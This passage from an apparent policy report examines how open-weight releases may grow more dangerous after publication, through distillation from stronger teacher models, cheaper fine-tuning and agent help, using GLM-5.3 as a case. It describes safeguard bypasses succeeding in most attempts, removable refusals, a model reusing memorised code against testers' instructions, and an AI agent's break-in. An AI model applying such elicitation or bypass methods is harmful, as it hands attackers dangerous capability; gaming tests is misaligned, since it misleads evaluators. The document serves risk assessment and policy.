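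These methods estimate different things, so averaging their results would make little sense. A stand-in is most useful for setting a minimum for the forecast. Suppose a developer's trend line predicts a rise of 8 points over six months, but an unreleased teacher that the public will have by then already produces a rise of 12. The forecast then has to start from 12, and the margin has to cover any further rise.

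### Fine-tuning with less skill and money

The projection has so far varied only the teacher model. Attackers' methods will also improve, and the same weights can become more capable without new training data.

Davidson, Denain and two co-authors surveyed ways to improve a trained model in 2023, including better prompts, tools and methods of choosing among several answers. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Developers now use many of these techniques routinely, so the gains can't simply be added to a current model's score. But they are a reason to repeat old tests with new tools. A developer could test a model it published two years ago with the tools of that time and again with today's, and use the difference as a first estimate of what the next two years might add.

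Better algorithms also make fine-tuning cheaper. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. As an illustration, if that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, an attack that costs $27,000 today would cost $1,000 in three years. Whatever the actual rate, a defence that works by making fine-tuning expensive gets weaker every year after release, even if nobody finds a flaw in it.

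Skill may matter more than money, because AI agents that can do the engineering would let more people attempt an attack. If, again for illustration, a hundred groups could retrain a model in 2026 and a thousand could in 2027, the expected number of attempts could grow tenfold while the model's score after expert fine-tuning stayed the same. The score helps estimate each group's chance of success but doesn't account for the number of groups.

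It is unclear how soon this will happen. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research. This suggests that agents already do a good deal of difficult machine-learning work under expert supervision. But Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Neither result closely matches an attacker's position, because the Anthropic researchers are experts and the Epoch AI tasks included designing graphics and drafting articles. An attacker mostly needs to repeat a published method, which is easier than original research.

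The agent's safeguards would offer limited protection, because training a model on harmless chemistry answers looks like ordinary commercial work, which the agent has little reason to refuse.

A developer can measure this on a harmless subject by asking people with no machine-learning experience to improve its model with an agent's help, then comparing their results with those of its own staff. If the staff raise the model's score by 20 points and the novices raise it by 5, the agent gives novices a quarter of the staff's gain. Repeating the test with each new agent would show how fast that share is growing and whether agents have begun to find better methods than the staff, in which case the developer's worst-case estimate would be too low.

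### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how long a set of weights will matter to an attacker. Several groups measure this gap by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached that score.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the ECI, and Raschka uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover hacking specifically.

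| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General capability, Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

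The lag changes over time, so a developer can't look up a fixed figure. It grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. It also depends on the subject. The lag in hacking has narrowed from AISI's range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. None of these groups measured the lag in biology or chemistry.

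Extending recent trends doesn't reliably predict when open models will catch up with closed ones. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is possible, but small changes in either rate would move the date by years. AISI also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

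All the estimates also start from the date a closed model became public. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

### How far ahead to look

One argument is that the forecast can stop at the date when someone else would have published an equally dangerous open-weight model anyway, because an attacker could then use that model and withholding the first would no longer protect anyone.

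Llama's history supports this. Claude 4 Opus came out on 22 May 2025 and, as a teacher, could bring Llama 3.3 70B close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level in chemistry. Six days later, DeepSeek published a new version of its open-weight R1, which Epoch AI scores at 142.2 for general capability, twelve points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker who wanted a capable model that no company was monitoring could download R1 and skip much of the work of improving Llama. R1's general score may not reflect its ability in chemistry, but the older Llama weights had probably lost much of their importance by the time Claude 4 Opus could make them more dangerous.

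The replacement date for a leading model may be close. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, the best Chinese and American open-weight models in early December 2026, are about three months apart on Raschka's measure, so a developer in Moonshot's position might expect a rival to match its model in roughly that time. A developer whose model is already behind another open one would not have to look ahead.

That last consequence brings back the problem of small increases that add up. Suppose four developers publish similar models in January, April, July and October. Each expects a rival to catch up within three months, so each tests with the teachers it expects to be available in that time, and all four models pass. The following February, a new teacher takes any of the four past the threshold. Every forecast was correct, but none extended to February, because each developer assumed the next release would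 make its own irrelevant.

The replacement argument also depends on what rivals do. If they apply the same danger threshold and withhold their models, no replacement arrives and the first model remains the best one available to attackers. A developer can't assume both that rivals will publish regardless of what it does and that careful testing will keep dangerous weights out of circulation. Its own release may also lead to a replacement sooner, since competitors can study the weights, build on them or hurry to match them.

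Two models with equal scores can also differ in how dangerous they become once attackers modify them. Llama 2 70B looked much safer than Mixtral until researchers paired each with a stronger model. A developer that names a rival's model as the replacement for its own should test the rival's weights with the same series of teacher models.

The replacement date is still the right horizon for marginal risk, because that is roughly when the release stops making a difference by itself. Absolute risk needs a longer horizon, because attackers and defenders both take time to act. The most patient attacker profiles that Zhang describes have more than six months. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a period in which organisations can prepare for capabilities that will soon be available without safeguards. Installing a software fix may take weeks, while developing a new vaccine or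 changing how suppliers screen DNA orders can take much longer, so a biology forecast should usually extend further ahead than a hacking forecast.

A longer horizon requires a larger margin, and beyond some point the margin would stop almost any capable model from passing. Instead of a single pass or fail, the developer can calculate how long the result lasts. Take an illustrative model that scores 60 after training on today's best teacher, against a threshold of 100. Its score should rise by 3 points a month as teachers improve, and the margin starts at 5 points and grows by 2 a month. After h months the total is

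60 + 3h + 5 + 2h

which reaches 100 after seven months. If a rival is likely to match the model in three months, the test covers the whole period in which the release adds to the risk. If defenders need a year to prepare, it falls five months short.

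## Release decisions and evidence gathered after release

Companies have so far justified releasing a model's weights by comparing the model with existing ones, not by forecasting later ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss and Thinking Machines released Inkling after judging that the models would add little to the risk from other open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing hacking material from its training, while Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

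### Two weeks between announcement and release

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the weights would follow in about two weeks. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.AI extended the later stages of training. The improvement was partly deliberate, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

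The table shows Z.AI's results for the new model and its predecessor. The figures for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, come from a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen on the day of the announcement. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in code. The other two tests measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
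|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Both GLM models were trained from the same base model, so the whole difference between the first two columns comes from further training. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights in June, and two months later it unintentionally showed how much attacking skill a capable team could add to a model of that kind. Few attackers have Z.AI's staff and computers, and they would have to start from the finished GLM-5.2 rather than Z.AI's internal versions. Still, anyone who in June took GLM-5.2's own score as its upper limit would have been badly wrong.

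Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its online service. It published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.AI also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Z.AI acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

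The two-week delay did give defenders some time. Z.AI said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. This helps if maintainers can write fixes and users can install them before attackers have the model, but two weeks is a short time to do both.

Z.AI's model card has sixteen rows of benchmark results but none from the safety evaluation. It also doesn't identify a result that would have stopped the release, so readers can't tell whether the evaluation could have prevented the release or only delayed it. Still, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that Z.AI was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly justify a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds.

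The licence gives Z.AI a little control over who hosts the model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that offers the model to others as a service must pass a Z.AI security review if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The requirement applies to the largest cloud companies, which are well placed to notice misuse, but not to smaller hosts or people running the model themselves. Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and that licence has no such requirement.

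### The framework Z.AI helped to write

Z.AI and Concordia AI set out a general procedure in their Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework in November 2026. Tse and colleagues ask a developer to consider four things together:

- the environments in which people will run the model
- the people who might misuse it
- the dangerous abilities that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it
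- society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh the fourth. Whether a given model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year, depending on whether hospitals have modern defences. The threshold is lower for open weights because publication widens the range of environments and users. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement and don't specify how much lower the threshold should be, so two careful companies could apply the framework to the same model and disagree.

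The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including from modified versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set for its type of risk | Suspend or postpone release |

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but they don't assign it to a zone. The example is awkward because the last stage removed most of the safeguards that a yellow-zone model depends on. Publishing the weights would fit the framework only if Z.AI had concluded by 28 August that the model belonged in the green zone even without its safeguards.

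The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level needs standardised tests, and one well below needs only the simplified evaluation mentioned earlier. This saves small developers a lot of work, and a weak model will often stay below the threshold even after an attacker has trained it. But a model far behind the frontier can also improve the most by learning from a stronger teacher, so its test results can become outdated sooner than those of a model near the frontier. The gap also grows after release, so a model that matched the frontier in August may be well below it a year later without being any safer.

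Tse and colleagues list five kinds of change as reasons to retest a model: training data, later-stage training methods, model architecture, tool use and agent abilities, and the form of release. All five are changes the developer makes to its own model, and a rival's new model is not on the list. A new outside assistant might loosely count as a change in tool use, but the surrounding text is about updates to the developer's product.

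The framework recommends a periodic review of whether "cumulative capability trends" have shifted the right threshold for release. Such a review would take a rival's progress into account when the developer judges its next model, but it wouldn't require anyone to retest the weights already in circulation. The framework would close this gap if it also required a retest whenever a public frontier model exceeds, by a stated amount, the strongest teacher used in the last test.

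### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to Tse and colleagues, the code asks developers of open models that pose this risk to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

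The Code requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. They must revise the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been materially undermined. A new teacher model that lifts a published model over a danger threshold would fit that wording, although the Code doesn't mention this case. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the models' capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A developer could argue that this exception covers weights it can no longer change.

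Under EU law, anyone who modifies a model heavily enough to change its capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. This is sensible for a company that adapts an open model for hospitals, but it offers no protection against attackers, who will not comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They don't have to reassess an unchanged model when a rival releases a new one. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the computing threshold,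 so a strong open-weight model could too.

Neither set of rules can require a recall, because nobody could carry one out. An updated assessment can at most prompt other people to act.

### Government evaluations after release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several open-weight models soon after their publication. It published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The assessment rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier, in hacking ability, and described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

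CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twenty days after Z.AI released the weights. Z.AI had delayed the release for fourteen days after the announcement. If CAISI had started on the day of the announcement and worked at the same speed, it would still have finished about a week too late to influence the release.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimated a somewhat longer gap. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice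 as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.AI's own figures.

The outside tests were most informative about safeguards. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models. An attacker didn't need to fine-tune GLM-5.3 to get around its safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.AI and sells restricted access to its own hacking model, but Irregular's result supports it, as does everything known about how easily refusals can be removed.

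These lags can make an open model look less useful to attackers than it is. NIST explains that when CAISI assessed Kimi K3, it switched off the closed American models' safeguards to compare raw ability. The public gets those models with safeguards on. An open-weight model four months behind could therefore help an attacker more than a more capable closed model.

Some scores may also be too high. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which testers had told it not to do.

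The institutes mostly test models only once, when they are new. This produces a good record of how capable each release was in its first weeks, but very little information about what GLM-5.2 could do today with a teacher model from December. A government institute is well suited to fill this gap by keeping a handful of widely downloaded older models and repeating the elicitation experiment on them whenever a much stronger frontier model comes out. It could use the same tasks each time and regrade the old answers.

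### Modified copies and reported misuse

Public repositories show some of what happens to weights after release. In early September, little more than a week after GLM-5.3's release, its page on Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantisations, which are copies compressed to run on cheaper computers. The low number of fine-tuned versions is unsurprising for a model with 753 billion parameters. The compressed copies matter because they make the same abilities available to people who couldn't run the original.

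Researchers can download popular derivatives and test whether their safeguards still work or their dangerous abilities have grown. They can also trace unlabelled copies. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a variant came from, and watermarks in the weights that can still be detected after some modification. A determined person can defeat both. The same tools would help show whether modified copies keep the original licence terms when someone uploads them, which they often don't.

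A model's repository page lists only the modified versions that people choose to upload and label. Someone preparing an attack has good reason to keep a modified model private, so the absence of dangerous versions from the page is very weak evidence that none exist. Download counts can overstate use, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same files many times.

Reports of actual misuse are even harder to interpret. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The published description doesn't establish which model ran the agents or whether the attackers would have failed without it. A frontier company can search its records for an account that did something similar, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such records. Victims usually see the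 attack but not the software behind it.

Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring abuse of comparable closed services as a substitute. This could reveal common types of misuse, such as the kinds of fraud people attempt, but it is likely to miss attackers who chose open weights to avoid being monitored.

For rare catastrophes, even perfect reporting would leave a developer nearly as uncertain as before. Suppose there is an even chance that a release is harmless, leaving the yearly probability of a major biological attack at 1%, or dangerous, raising it to 3%. These numbers are illustrative. If a year passes without an attack, the probability that the release was dangerous is

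0.97 / (0.97 + 0.99) = 49.5%

After five years without an attack, it is still about 47%. A tripling of the risk would almost certainly go unnoticed, because an attack was unlikely either way. But for common harms such as phishing, a few months of data could show a change if investigators knew which model the criminals had used.

Evidence gathered after release is also biased toward optimism because slower attackers may not have had time to act. The most patient attackers in Zhang's profiles take more than six months, and by early December GLM-5.3 had been public for just over three months.

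### What a bad retest can still change

If a government institute finds that training GLM-5.3 with a new frontier model as its teacher pushes it over a danger threshold in chemistry, Z.AI can't change the weights it has already released. Other people can still make the attack harder or limit the damage.

The quickest remedy is for the company that runs the teacher to restrict detailed answers in the relevant branch of chemistry to vetted users, or to look for accounts that collect thousands of such answers. This would stop only attackers who hadn't yet gathered their training data. It would also stop working once someone publishes an open-weight model that is as good a teacher, because attackers could then generate the answers on their own computers. If chemistry follows the lags measured in other subjects, a restriction might be effective for two to seven months.

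Platforms that host models can remove dangerous derivatives, check the identity of anyone who downloads certain files, and monitor customers who run models on the platforms' machines. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms as the main remaining point of control. The platforms can considerably inconvenience a casual user, but they cannot stop an attacker who already has a copy of GLM-5.3.

Defenders can use the warning to decide what to fix first, such as by installing software patches or tightening checks on chemical orders. This is the only response that also works against attackers who have finished preparing, but it requires someone to tell the defenders. Testers would do better to brief them privately before announcing the result, because a public report that a certain teacher model works well would also help attackers.

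Finally, the retest can change how a developer releases its next model. If GLM-5.3 gained more than Z.AI had expected, Z.AI should assume a steeper rise for the next model and allow a larger safety margin. Thinking Machines similarly says that models a company has held back may become safe to publish as defences improve. It admits that it has not yet settled what evidence should move a model from one stage of access to the next.

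### Who answers for later uplift

Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications made after release as an open question. The question gets harder when the modification uses a third company's model.

The case against the open-weight developer is that it made the only irreversible choice. An elicitation attack needs a model that doesn't refuse, and only open weights guarantee one. These attacks have been public knowledge since Kaunismaa and colleagues published their results, so a developer can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen a better teacher model. The developer also benefits commercially from releasing the weights, while other people bear the risk.

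The open-weight developer can argue that it never trained its model on dangerous chemistry and can't know what other companies will build. If it were responsible for every future model that might teach its own, no amount of testing would be enough, and only the owners of closed models could safely stay in business. The frontier company supplies the missing knowledge, is paid for each answer, and can still change its service.

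The frontier company can reasonably reply that the answers it sold were harmless and that chemists rely on them. Restricting them would burden thousands of legitimate customers because another developer released an open-weight model without durable safeguards. If only this company restricted them, attackers could use a competitor.

I find it more useful to ask what each company could have found out before its own decision. The open-weight developer has to guess about the future frontier models whose answers could be used to train its model, but the frontier company can download the open-weight models that already exist. Before it launches a new model, it can fine-tune the most popular ones on the new model's harmless answers and measure the result. This experiment replaces the hardest part of the forecast, and the company can still limit or postpone its launch in response.

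This suggests that the open-weight developer should be responsible for the teacher models it could reasonably have expected over a period it announced in advance, and the frontier company for testing its new model as a teacher for weights that are already public. The frontier company's testing will be limited, because fine-tuning a model as large as GLM-5.3 is expensive and no company can test every variant. If the new teacher is itself an open-weight model, its developer has both duties and loses the ability to respond once it releases the model.

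### What withholding weights would cost

A developer that withholds its weights prevents some harm, but also some beneficial uses, including defensive ones. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent after guardrails on American frontier models had prevented them from helping. GLM-5.2 was useful for this work because of its lack of restraint, which also worries Anthropic.

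Openness also helps safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights directly, for example by finding a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusals. Tse and colleagues list other benefits of openness, namely privacy, use in places without reliable internet access, versions for neglected languages, and less concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

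Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the password-locked models, weighed these benefits against the possible deaths in a 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Greenblatt expected that open weights able to give novices serious help with biological weapons would cause many deaths on average. But Greenblatt also thought that open models might reduce the larger danger of people losing control of AI, by letting more researchers study it. The argument depends on how large that second danger is and how much open weights would reduce it. Someone who thinks that loss of control is unlikely, or that researchers could do the same work with older models, should firmly oppose releasing a model that can give novices such help.

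Many of the benefits don't require full publication. Thinking Machines says hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the company's servers, provides most of them while letting the company monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a reason to favor it. Hosted access would do little for a hospital that can't send its data elsewhere, or for a country that doesn't want to depend on a foreign firm.

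If a rival will soon publish an equivalent model, withholding a model prevents less harm but also delays its benefits for less time. The rival's release therefore doesn't change whether the harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost, though developers often argue that it makes withholding pointless. For example, a release might add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months, withholding prevents about 250 of those deaths and delays the benefits by the same three months.

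The irreversibility of releasing weights is a reason to wait, because new evidence can still change the decision before release. Another week or two might have been enough for Z.AI to include CAISI's assessment, and would have only slightly delayed the release of a model that its customers could already use online.
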